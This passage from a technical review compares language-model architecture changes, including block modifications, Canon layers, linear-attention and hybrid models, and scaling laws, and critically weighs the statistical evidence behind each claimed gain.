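| Squared ReLU | Replaces SwiGLU with a wider, ungated layer | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| QK-Norm and GeGLU | Combines the two | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| GeGLU | Replaces SiLU with GELU in the gate | +0.05 | Not run |
| Diff-Attn | Subtracts one attention pattern from another | −0.50 | Not run |
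| LayerScale | Multiplies layer outputs by learned factors that start near zero | −0.91 | Not run |
| HyperConnections | Adds a second, slower residual stream | −2.03 | Diverged |
| AttnRes | Replaces the running total with a learned mixture of earlier layers' outputs | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Multiplies attention scores by a factor that depends on text length | −6.21 | Diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | Computes each attention weight separately, without softmax | −16.12 | −18.03 |

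Zhao and colleagues divided each change's difference from the baseline by the baseline's standard deviation and treated anything beyond two standard deviations as a nominal effect. By that standard, six changes helped, six hurt, and seven, including GeGLU, were indistinguishable from the baseline. They then applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, here 19. Squared ReLU's corrected p-value was 0.35, so its half-point gain could easily be chance. Only two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant after the correction.

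HybridNorm then failed at 3 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues tried three seeds, and each time training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. SSMax and HyperConnections, each tried with one seed, also diverged. All three changes were unstable under this training recipe, but a lower learning rate might have prevented the failures.

### Whether any improvement is established

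Three runs are too few to measure noise precisely. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.21 points estimated from three runs has a 95% interval from about 0.11 to 1.3, but the main analysis treats 0.21 as exact. An ordinary t-test, which allows for this uncertainty, gives HybridNorm's single run a p-value of about 0.11 even before correction. Zhao and colleagues write in one place that each seed changed both the data order and the starting weights, and in another that the data order stayed fixed. If it stayed fixed, their estimate leaves out part of the noise.

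The evidence for Softpick is better because it has three runs. They scored 49.22%, 49.05% and 49.31%, all above the baseline's best run of 48.53%. A t-test, which accounts for how few runs there are, gives a p-value of 0.0053. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by 19, giving 0.10, so Softpick does not pass. It would pass the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, because the three largest failures have smaller p-values and so raise its threshold to about 0.0105. Softpick probably helps slightly in this setting, but no change tested at 1.2 billion weights meets the stricter standard for improvement that Zhao and colleagues chose.

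There is another complication, which is that the Softpick they tested is not the published one. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, define the attention weight for score xᵢ as

ReLU(e^(xᵢ) − 1) / Σⱼ |e^(xⱼ) − 1|

Zhao and colleagues instead compute ReLU(softmax(x)ᵢ − 1/n), where n is the number of tokens available. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and −1, the published formula gives weights of about 0.73, 0.20 and 0. Zhao and colleagues' formula gives 0.37, 0 and 0, because it removes every weight below the average and shrinks the rest. The published version also did much worse at a similar size. Zhuri and colleagues found it about as good as softmax in a model with 340 million parameters, but with 1.8 billion its training loss was 0.12 higher and its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, was 5.9 points lower. The result from Zhao and colleagues is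 therefore evidence for a new variant and does not replicate the original.

The results at 3 billion weights give some further support. All seven promising changes that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.93 to 1.69 points. But the seven comparisons share one baseline run, so an unlucky baseline would inflate every gain. If the noise is the same as at 1.2 billion weights, the baseline would have to be more than four standard deviations low to explain all seven gains, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure the noise at 3 billion. The order of the seven also changed considerably. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and QK-Norm with GeGLU rose to first.

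Zhao and colleagues deliberately did not tune the training settings for each change, arguing that this would bring back differences in tuning effort. A gain is therefore more convincing than a loss, because a change that does worse under shared settings might do better with its own. LayerScale, for example, starts by multiplying every layer's output by 0.0001, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may learn too slowly under the shared settings to catch up within 23 billion tokens.

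Some of the larger failures may come from the implementation. Their sigmoid attention divides each weight by the text length, so with 1,024 tokens no attention weight can exceed about 0.001, whereas softmax can give a single token a weight close to 1. Other weights in the model would have to be roughly a thousand times larger to retrieve one token's information at full strength. They also write that SSMax's initial scaling matches the baseline's, but this appears to be an error, because the factor they give would make the attention scores at least eight times larger. For HyperConnections, they left out the part that mixes the streams before each layer, because their code could not support it. Unlike Narang and colleagues, they do not report asking the inventors to check the code.

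### When loss and test scores disagree

Sigmoid attention's loss was 2.547, only 2.4% above the baseline's 2.489, although its average accuracy fell by 16 points. SSMax and AttnRes had almost the same accuracy, 42.1% and 42.2%, but their losses were 2.563 and 2.817, so two models that do equally badly on the tests can differ widely in how well they predict ordinary text.

Averaging can produce this gap. Suppose that one token in a hundred can be predicted only by finding a particular word earlier in the passage. If a model can no longer do this and its loss on those tokens rises by 5, its average loss rises by only 0.05. Sigmoid attention fits this pattern, since its accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 42% to nearly zero. Zhao and colleagues report that scores on the other 11 tests each fell by 3 to 8 points. Those figures imply an average drop of at most 11 points, not 16, so the size of the gap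 is doubtful, though the failure is clear.

Zhao and colleagues go a little too far when they argue that a ranking by loss alone would have missed these failures. Sigmoid attention's loss was 0.058 higher than the baseline's, while retraining the baseline on different hardware changed its loss by only 0.015. The loss therefore showed that sigmoid attention was worse, but greatly understated how much worse.

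The 2021 results contain a gap of similar size. Transparent attention's loss was 2% above the baseline's, but its SuperGLUE score was 17 points lower. Such cases were exceptions. Across all the variants Narang and colleagues tested, the ranking by loss had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the ranking on SuperGLUE, 0.80 with summarisation and 0.69 with question answering. Loss is useful for screening variants first, but a change to attention also needs a test that depends on finding specific information in the text.

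### Canon layers and the meaning of a null result

Finding no difference is good evidence of no difference only if the experiment could have detected one. The evidence of no difference between GeGLU and SwiGLU is fairly good. If the noise estimate from Zhao and colleagues is right, their result rules out a difference of more than about half a point. The two also had losses within 0.003 of each other in the experiments by Shazeer and by Narang and colleagues. Few of the other null results have been repeated, and the history of Canon layers shows how a real gain can go unnoticed.

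A Canon layer gives each token direct access to the three tokens before it. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu defines it as

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the list of numbers at position t, and each w is a learned list of the same length. The full version applies this operation in four places: before attention; to the queries, keys and values; before the feed-forward layer; and inside the feed-forward layer. This increases the number of weights in the model by only 0.07% to 0.15%.

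Canon layers are meant to relieve attention of simple local work. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later another "A", and the model should predict "B". The first A's position cannot receive information from B, which comes after it, so a transformer typically needs one attention layer to copy information about A into B's position and another to find that position from the later A. A Canon layer can do the copying directly.

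Allen-Zhu first tested the idea in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, using small models and artificial tasks. In one task, the model had to list everything that a given item in a network depended on, directly or indirectly. Canon layers raised the smallest model's accuracy from 42% to 84% on networks of up to 70 items, and the largest model's from 53% to 65% on networks of up to 110. But when Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, adding Canon layers to a standard Llama brought no clear gain. Changing the random seed alone moved most test scores by 1 to 4 points, and some by as much as 9.

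The later experiment used at least ten times as much text. It compared Llama with LlamaCanon, which adds the full set of Canon layers, in four settings. Each model was trained at its two best learning rates, for 16 runs in total. Each pair of models used the same data, data order, seed and schedule. The table shows accuracy without and with the Canon layers, using the better learning rate for each test. MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, is also one of the 13 tests in the average.

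| Model size and training tokens | Average of 13 tests | MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7% → 58.9% | 44.5% → 47.0% | 25.5% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7% → 58.7% | 45.5% → 46.8% | 36.7% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3% → 63.8% | 53.2% → 56.1% | 32.0% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9% → 67.7% | 60.6% → 62.4% | 27.7% |

The gains are 0.8 to 1.5 points on the average and 1.3 to 2.9 on MMLU. Allen-Zhu did not repeat any run with a new seed, because one run of the 8-billion-weight model costs about $100,000, but the consistency of the results partly makes up for this. LlamaCanon had the higher average in all eight pairs, and in every setting its worse run beat Llama's better one by at least 0.6 points. If Canon had no effect and the pairs were independent, the probability of eight wins out of eight would be 1 in 256. The pairs share data and a seed,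 so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

The last column shows how much earlier LlamaCanon first reached Llama's final MMLU score. For the largest model, Allen-Zhu rounds the saving in tokens to 30%. MMLU scores fluctuate by 2 to 3 points during training, so a model can reach the target early by luck. Smoothing the curve changed the estimate for the largest model only slightly, to between 25.5% and 28.1%. The estimates for the smallest model are much less stable. With the original code, Canon layers also made each training step about 13% slower, so a 30% saving in tokens would cut training time by about 20%. Allen-Zhu has since reduced the slowdown to between 2.1% and 3.3% in tests on a 4-billion-weight model.

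Besides adding Canon layers, LlamaCanon applies rotary position encoding to only a quarter of each query and key, while Llama applies it to the whole of each. Separating the effects of these two changes would require runs of LlamaCanon with full encoding and Llama with quarter encoding, which the 16 runs do not include. In the artificial tasks, Canon layers helped when the encoding was full, and reducing the encoding helped further. Canon layers therefore probably account for part of the gain in ordinary text, and the reduced encoding may account for some of it too.

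Allen-Zhu's later experiment on ordinary text used a better dataset as well as more tokens, and Allen-Zhu acknowledges that either could have made the gain visible. The earlier experiment may have missed the gain because of noise or because the benefit had not yet developed, and more seeds would help only with noise. Zhao and colleagues trained their models on less than a quarter as many tokens as that earlier experiment used, so their experiment can show which changes help early in training but cannot rule out benefits that appear later.

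The choice of test can also hide a difference. Allen-Zhu cites work by Bertsch and colleagues (2026), who compared 26 transformer variants with 7 to 8 billion weights. They found that scores on short texts did not predict how well the models performed after developers extended them to handle longer texts.

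## Transformers compared with models that replace attention

Canon layers and most other changes to the transformer block leave attention in place. Linear models such as Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet replace it with a fixed-size memory. They now do about as well as transformers of the same size on standard benchmarks, but are worse at finding a particular fact in a text. Adding a few attention layers removes most of that weakness.

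### How a fixed-size memory works

An attention layer stores a key and a value for every token and compares each new query with all the stored keys. A linear layer also computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each token, but it adds the keys and values into a single table of numbers, S. Gated linear attention updates the table by

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ) + vₜkₜᵀ

and reads it with oₜ = Sₜqₜ. The entry of vkᵀ in row i and column j is vᵢkⱼ. Diag(αₜ) shrinks the columns of the old table by amounts that the layer computes from the current token. If nothing shrinks, the output is the sum of all past values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key and the query. That is attention without the softmax, and leaving out the softmax is what lets the layer add everything up in advance.

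Gated DeltaNet adds a correction called the delta rule:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

Here αₜ is a single number. The layer first reads what the table returns for the new key, then stores only the difference between that and the new value. Suppose a program sets x to 5 and later to 7, and the layer produces the same key of length 1 both times. Without shrinking, gated linear attention returns 5 + 7 = 12 for that key. With β = 1, the delta rule adds 7 − 5 = 2 to the stored 5 and returns 7. Different keys can still interfere. If each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be at right angles to each other. With more keys than that, reading one value also brings in parts of others.

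A Gated DeltaNet layer needs much less memory than a full-attention layer on long texts. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a model with 7 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. One of its full-attention layers would store 8,192 numbers per token, or 268 million for a text of 32,768 tokens. A Gated DeltaNet layer stores 552,960 numbers regardless of the text's length, about as many as the attention layer would store for 68 tokens.

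### The limit on copying

Suppose a model has to read a string and then reproduce it. After the last letter, its output can depend only on its weights, which are the same for every string, and on its memory. A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ possible states, and each state leads to one output, so the model can reproduce at most 2ᵇ strings. With 10 bits, it can reproduce at most 1,024 of the 17,576 three-letter strings, so it must fail on at least 94% of them.

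In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove a general limit on copying. Given random strings of length L from an alphabet of D letters, a model with b bits of memory can correctly copy at most a fraction 2ᵇ/Dᴸ of them, regardless of its number of weights or how much it computes at each step. No training method can remove this limit. The same bound applies to transformers, but their memory grows with the length of the text.

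The paper also shows how a two-layer transformer can copy text. The model takes the last n tokens it has written, finds the same n tokens in the original, and outputs the token that followed them. This can fail only if a run of n tokens repeats in the original. For 1,000 random letters and n = 6, the probability of a repeat is below 0.4%.

In practice, models often operate well below this limit. A memory of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each could in principle hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Jelassi and colleagues therefore also tested what models learn, using transformers and Mamba models (the predecessor of Mamba2) with about 160 million weights. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, a transformer with a suitable position encoding copied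 1,000 letters almost perfectly, while Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters.

Fixed memory is a much smaller handicap when a model receives the search target before the text it must search. In two lookup tasks, models had to find a short target sequence in a string and output what came next. Mamba handled strings longer than those in training perfectly when the target came before the string, because it could ignore everything that did not match, but it did poorly on them when the target came after.

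The weakness also appeared in models trained on ordinary text. A transformer with 410 million weights beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at finding one number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text than transformers of the same size. Both families were trained on the same dataset with the same tokenizer, but by different teams, so their training recipes may also have differed.

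### Forty-eight linear models

Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* compares linear models under much tighter controls. Allen-Zhu trained 48 of them on 1 trillion tokens each, across three families, three sizes, and two or three learning rates, with and without Canon layers.

The usual versions of these models differ in more than their update rules. At a width of 2,048, Gated DeltaNet has 1.5 times as much memory per block as gated linear attention, and Mamba2 has twice as much. Allen-Zhu gave all three the same memory and the same split of weights between memory layers and feed-forward layers. At each learning rate, the models also trained on the same batches in the same order, except for one run that lost the order partway. Allen-Zhu improved gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet by shrinking a gate that took up a third of the memory layer's weights and using the freed weights elsewhere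 in the layer. To match Mamba2 to the other models, Allen-Zhu replaced half of its memory layers with feed-forward layers, so the Mamba2 results apply to that variant.

The table shows average accuracy on 13 standard tests, without and with Canon layers, using the best learning rate for each test.

| Model | 1.3 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 57.7% → 58.9% | 62.3% → 63.8% | 66.9% → 67.7% |
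| Mamba2 | 58.1% → 58.1% | 62.4% → 63.6% | 67.3% → 67.2% |
| Gated linear attention | 56.9% → 59.7% | 63.0% → 64.2% | 67.6% → 68.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0% → 59.4% | 63.7% → 64.2% | 68.0% → 68.2% |

Without Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet beats gated linear attention by 0.4 to 1.1 points. With Canon layers, the two score within 0.3 points of each other at every size, and their training losses become nearly identical. Gated linear attention with Canon layers also beats Mamba2 by 0.6 to 1.6 points.

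Canon layers only mix information from neighbouring tokens. If the delta rule's advantage came from managing long-term memory better, it should have remained when Canon layers were added. Instead it nearly disappeared, which suggests that the delta rule had mostly been providing local mixing in a more complicated way. Consistent with this, Canon layers help gated linear attention most, Gated DeltaNet about half as much and Mamba2 least, and the same order holds for training loss at all eight combinations of size and learning rate. Such interactions can make ablations misleading, because researchers who tested the delta rule without Canon layers would credit it with a benefit that a much simpler component can provide.

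The tie has an exception on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, where Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers leads by 1.3 points at 3 billion weights and 1.0 at 8 billion. Without training runs repeated on different random seeds, it is hard to tell whether this lead is real or due to chance. The delta rule is meant to let a model correct something it stored earlier. The standard tests rarely require this, so they could miss any benefit from it.

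When all three models have Canon layers, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet also score slightly above Llama at every size. That comparison is less well controlled. The transformers were trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, while the linear models used 16,384 tokens at the smallest size, 12,288 at the middle size and 4,096 at the largest. The linear models also used batches a half to a third as large, which gave them two to three times as many updates, and they had an extra learning rate to choose from at the two smaller sizes. Allen-Zhu argues that these differences favour the linear models. If so, their small lead on standard tests may not come from their architecture, and any test they lose is stronger evidence for transformers.

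### Finding a birth year

Models that replace attention do clearly worse than transformers on a simple retrieval test. The model reads five sentences that each give one person's birth year, then has to complete a sentence with the first person's year. Unrelated Wikipedia text separates the five sentences, and only its length varies. Guessing among the five years would score 20%.

With no unrelated text, every model scored at least 99.1%. With 500 unrelated tokens, the transformers stayed at 99.5% or above, while the linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000, the best 8-billion-weight linear model scored 68.2%, while both transformers of that size scored above 97%. All the models had trained on much longer texts.

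Standard tests don't show this difference. One Gated DeltaNet model with Canon layers averaged 67.9% on the 13 tests, compared with 67.1% for a Llama model with Canon layers and the same learning rate. With 2,000 unrelated tokens, the Gated DeltaNet model found the birth year 68.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the Llama model.

A common retrieval test, the needle in a haystack, also fails to show the gap. The model has to find an artificial sentence about a "special magic number" in a long text. With texts of 500 tokens, all the models scored at least 99.4%. Allen-Zhu explains that such a sentence stands out from its surroundings, which gives the model a strong signal to store it, whereas a birth year looks like any other detail.

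The counting argument cannot explain these failures, because even the smallest linear models store 524,288 numbers in each memory layer, and five names and years need only a few hundred bits. The question comes last, so a linear model has to learn to keep the names and years in memory while hundreds of other tokens change that memory. A transformer keeps every token and doesn't have to learn this. The linear models improve with size, scoring at least 94.9% at 8 billion weights with 500 unrelated tokens, so the gap looks like a difference in learning speed. Allen-Zhu leaves open whether much longer training or better data would close it.

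The delta rule does not reliably help here either. With Canon layers and 2,000 unrelated tokens, Gated DeltaNet scored 47.9%, 54.9% and 68.2% at the three sizes, and gated linear attention scored 48.3%, 71.4% and 66.6%.

### When every model fails

A harder version of the test adds one step of reasoning. The text gives the birth years of three people, then matches each of three more people with one of the first three who was born in the same year. The model must give the birth year of one person in the second group without writing down any intermediate steps. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

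Even with no unrelated text, every model except the 8-billion-weight transformers scored within 5 points of guessing. Those transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when the text included 500 unrelated tokens. Allen-Zhu also tried several hybrids of attention and linear layers, and none solved the task reliably.

The architectures all score near chance because the test is too hard for models trained this way, so their equal scores don't show that they are equally good at this kind of reasoning. They do differ when the training data is designed to teach the skill. On an artificial task of following chains of facts, small transformers with Canon layers soon became almost perfect, while the linear models struggled to reach 99% on chains of one or two steps. The near-chance scores also don't measure what the models could do if they first wrote out the intermediate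 person's name.

### What transformers find hard

Transformers, in turn, have trouble keeping track of something that changes many times. Suppose a program gives five variables different values, repeatedly swaps pairs of them, and then prints the value of one. To predict the output, a model that updates its memory at each token can apply the swaps one at a time, but a transformer has to work out the result in a fixed number of layers, however many swaps there are.

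The delta rule can swap two values if its step size β can go up to 2. Without the new value and the shrinking, the update multiplies the table by I − βkkᵀ. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 1, this turns a row (a, b) into two copies of the average of a and b, which erases the difference between them. With β = 2, it gives (b, a). Gated DeltaNet normally keeps β below 1, so Merrill and colleagues doubled it.

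They prove that no transformer of fixed depth can track such swaps over arbitrarily long texts. The proof assumes a conjecture from complexity theory, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which was unproven when they wrote. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) points out that the proof also assumes an idealised form of attention and a model that cannot write out intermediate steps. Like the limit on copying, this is a limit in principle, but it is more conditional.

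Merrill and colleagues then combined the two problems in one task. The variables hold positions in a long list of zeros and ones, and after many swaps the model has to output the entry that one variable points to. A transformer cannot track the swaps and a linear model cannot store an arbitrarily long list, but a hybrid can do both, using its linear layers for the swaps and its attention for the lookup. Tests on small four-layer models matched the theory. With up to 128 swaps and 128 list entries, the hybrid's accuracy stayed essentially perfect while the other two got worse. Without the doubled β, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% on the hardest setting, where guessing would score 50%.

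### Adding a few attention layers

Hybrids avoid the limit on copying because their attention layers still store every token. They should also learn retrieval more easily, since it no longer depends on the linear layers alone. Bae, Acun and colleagues tested this at Meta in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), using models of about 1 billion weights.

They compared five designs at equal data, with 60 billion tokens each, and at equal compute, with up to 73 billion tokens for designs that needed less compute per token. Both hybrids had eleven Mamba2 layers. One also had two attention layers, and the other had two mixed layers, in which half of the heads used attention and half used Mamba2. The last two columns show how the equal-compute models scored after further training on summarising reports and on answering trivia questions.

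| Design | Loss, equal data | Loss, equal compute | Summaries | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 attention layers | 2.750 | 2.750 | 20.6 | 51.9 |
| 3 attention, 13 sliding-window | 2.741 | 2.724 | 18.9 | 52.0 |
| 13 Mamba2 | 2.758 | 2.736 | 13.1 | 36.5 |
| 2 attention, 11 Mamba2 | 2.735 | 2.716 | 19.6 | 51.7 |
| 2 mixed, 11 Mamba2 | 2.728 | 2.709 | 20.8 | 51.0 |

Pure Mamba2 did much worse than the transformer on both tasks, even though its loss at equal compute was lower. Two attention layers removed nearly all of that deficit. *Physics of Language Models* cites an earlier comparison at 8 billion weights in which adding attention to Mamba2 also improved phone-book lookup.

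The sliding-window model is an important control because it has no linear layers. At equal compute, it achieved about three quarters of the first hybrid's improvement in loss over the transformer. Much of the hybrid's advantage may therefore come from replacing full attention with something more local that uses less compute, rather than from any strength particular to Mamba2.

The number of attention layers mattered less than having some. At equal data, a hybrid with one attention layer among twelve Mamba2 layers had a loss of 2.741, and an even split had a loss of 2.725. The position of the attention layers mattered more than their number, and hybrids with attention first did worse than models using only attention or only Mamba2 layers.

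Merrill and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Gated DeltaNet, using the same data and optimiser settings at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion weights. At the largest size, the transformer's average error on a set of maths, code and question-answering tasks was 0.682 bits per byte. Pure Gated DeltaNet scored 0.677, and a hybrid with one attention layer in four scored 0.669. Hybrids with more or less attention scored in between. A Mamba2 hybrid scored 0.698, worse than the transformer, which conflicts with Meta's result. The two studies used different proportions of attention, amounts of training and measures, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

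The theory about swaps does not seem to explain the hybrid's advantage. Without the doubled β, the hybrid scored 0.667, slightly better than with it. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their argument that a model learns language more efficiently when it can express more problems.

These size-by-size comparisons also favor the hybrids, which have more weights than transformers of the same nominal size. To correct for this, Merrill and colleagues fitted a formula for loss that uses the exact number of weights. From it, they estimated that a transformer would need 1.68 times as many tokens as a hybrid with 7 billion weights to reach the same loss. The projection is uncertain. At a budget of 10²² operations, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

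### A hybrid at full scale

The largest of these tests is Olmo Hybrid, which has 7 billion weights and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. It follows the design of OLMo3 but uses Gated DeltaNet in the three quarters of layers where OLMo3 has sliding-window attention. The baseline, OLMo3, therefore needs less compute than a model with full attention in every layer. Merrill and colleagues changed the rest of the model and its training recipe only slightly, to keep the size and speed similar.

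During pretraining, the hybrid reached OLMo3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. At the end of pretraining, it was ahead by 3.4 to 3.7 points on maths and on two groups of multiple-choice tests, but behind by 2.5 on code and 1.7 on other question answering. After further training on selected data, it was ahead in all five areas. The two models' training was less well matched in that stage, because the hybrid was trained with a larger batch size and its final weights combined those from two separate runs.

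The hybrid also did better on long texts. On RULER, a set of retrieval tests, it scored 85.0% with texts of 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9% for OLMo3. But the released hybrid drops rotary position encoding before its long-text training. When both models used OLMo3's method of extending the encoding, the hybrid scored 76.9%, so its lead fell from 14 points to 6. With texts of 4,000 tokens, OLMo3 scored higher, 95.8% to 92.8%.

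The hybrid's advantage only partly carried over to post-training. Merrill and colleagues applied most of OLMo3's post-training recipe to the hybrid, with nearly the same data. The hybrid finished 4.5 points ahead on MMLU but scored 10.1% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 23.5% for OLMo3. The researchers suspect that the data suited OLMo3 better and that rounding errors in the text-generation software built up in the hybrid's memory. If so, the AIME gap does not show that hybrids are worse at mathematics.

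## Training length and model size

Making a model larger or training it longer usually lowers its loss, often by more than changing its architecture does. The result of comparing two designs therefore depends on how the experimenter measures training, and it may not hold at other model sizes.

### Steps, epochs and tokens

A step is one update of the weights. Large language models often train on most of their text only once, so their developers usually measure training length in tokens rather than epochs. The number of tokens equals the number of steps times the number of tokens per batch, so two models trained for 100,000 steps process different amounts of text if one uses larger batches.

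A model with four times as many weights needs about four times as much arithmetic per token, so "trained for the same time" is ambiguous when models differ in size. It can mean the same number of steps, tokens, operations or hours.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

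L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model and dataset became, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training. A and B are fitted constants, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

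Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, quote Hoffmann's values as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. With these values, the formula gives the following losses for three training runs:

| Weights | Tokens | Operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.58 |
| 4 billion | 20 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.45 |
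| 4 billion | 5 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.70 |

The larger model is better at equal tokens and worse at equal compute, although all three runs share a design and a recipe.

### Turning a gain into compute

If a developer divides compute well between size and tokens, the reducible loss, L − E, falls roughly as a power of compute C:

L − E = kC^(−s)

A better design may lower k. Suppose s is 0.05 and a new design lowers the reducible loss by 1%. To get the same improvement from the old design, a developer would have to multiply compute by (1/0.99)^(1/0.05), or about 1.22. This factor is called a compute multiplier, and it is very sensitive to s. Hoffmann's values imply an s of about 0.15, which lowers the multiplier for the same 1% improvement to about 1.07. The multiplier also depends on whether the 1% refers to reducible or total loss. For the first model in the table, 1% of the total loss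 is 2.9% of the reducible loss.

A single multiplier is valid only if both designs have the same slope s. On a graph with logarithmic axes, their reducible losses then form parallel lines a constant horizontal distance apart. If the old design has slope s₁ and the new one has slope s₂, the multiplier is proportional to C^(1 − s₁/s₂), so it changes with the budget. With slopes of 0.067 and 0.093, it nearly doubles for every tenfold increase in compute. When the slopes differ, a claim that one design is "twice as efficient" is true at only one budget. If the old design's loss levels off above the new design's loss, no amount of compute will let it match the new design, and the multiplier doesn't exist.

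### BERT and RoBERTa

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Several newer models soon beat it, and many readers credited the new designs. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture nearly unchanged and trained it much more. BERT trained for 1 million steps with batches of 256 passages. RoBERTa's longest run had half as many steps but batches of about 8,000, so it processed about 16 times as many passages.

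On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the large version of BERT scored 86.6%. RoBERTa, which used BERT's design with more training, scored 90.2%. XLNet, a newer model than BERT with a different training task and some changes to attention, had scored 89.8% after training on more text than BERT. BERT had therefore been undertrained, and its design could match the newer one.

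Longer training accounted for only part of the improvement. RoBERTa's first run scored 89.0% with about as much text as BERT's dataset, but it used larger batches and a simpler training task, and processed about three times as many passages. Ten times as much data then added 0.3 points, and five times as many steps added another 0.9. XLNet also outperformed the original BERT, scoring 88.4% with a similar dataset, the same batch size and the same number of steps. Some of that advantage may have come from its training task, which is part of the recipe.

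### How to divide compute between size and data

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Developers used this result to choose the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues instead found an exponent of about 0.5, which means that with ten times the compute, a developer should increase model size and tokens by a factor of about 3.2 each. They then trained Chinchilla, which beat larger models trained with similar compute on fewer tokens.

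Both teams studied transformers. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the disagreement through more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million weights. They began with a setup like Kaplan's and corrected it step by step. These are their results on one of two datasets:

| Setup | Exponent for the best model size |
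|---|---|
| Similar to Kaplan's | 0.835 |
| Also counting the output layer's arithmetic | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Also matching the fall in learning rate to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, with no fall in learning rate | 0.497 |

Leaving out the output layer understated the computation by about 10% in large models and about 90% in the smallest. Warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the optimal training run for some small models. Those models needed extra tokens to complete it, which made the optimal number of tokens seem to grow slowly with compute. Kaplan's fixed batch size also gave small models only a few hundred updates.

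Hoffmann's team had suspected a different cause, that Kaplan did not match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that correcting this lowered the loss substantially but barely changed the exponent. The shorter warm-up and the optimiser tuning changed the exponent more, because they lowered the loss mostly in small models. A training recipe that suits large models better than small ones will therefore distort a scaling law even if the large models are well trained.

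Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the difference between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results to how the weights were counted. Kaplan's team had left out the weights of the embedding table, which make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate models in Kaplan's size range, left out the same weights, and obtained an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. When they trained five very small models, the exponent was 0.49 with all weights counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

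The two explanations differ partly because they start from different numbers. Kaplan's exponent was 0.88 before a correction for batch size and 0.73 after it. Porian and colleagues mainly explain the first figure, while Pearce and Song explain the second, and starting from the lower figure leaves less for tuning to explain. Pearce and Song's simulation also assumes that Hoffmann's formula holds for models with under a thousand weights, far smaller than any that Hoffmann's team trained. Both groups attribute much of the disagreement to how the researchers measured the size of small models.

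### Whether architecture changes the slope

If architectures differ only in k, a test on small models shows which will be better at any size, but if their slopes differ, the ranking can reverse. The early evidence was mixed. Gundlach and colleagues recount that Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found little change in exponents across architectures, while Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers scaled more steeply than older networks in speech modelling. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one depended on size, so at least some of the slopes must have differed.

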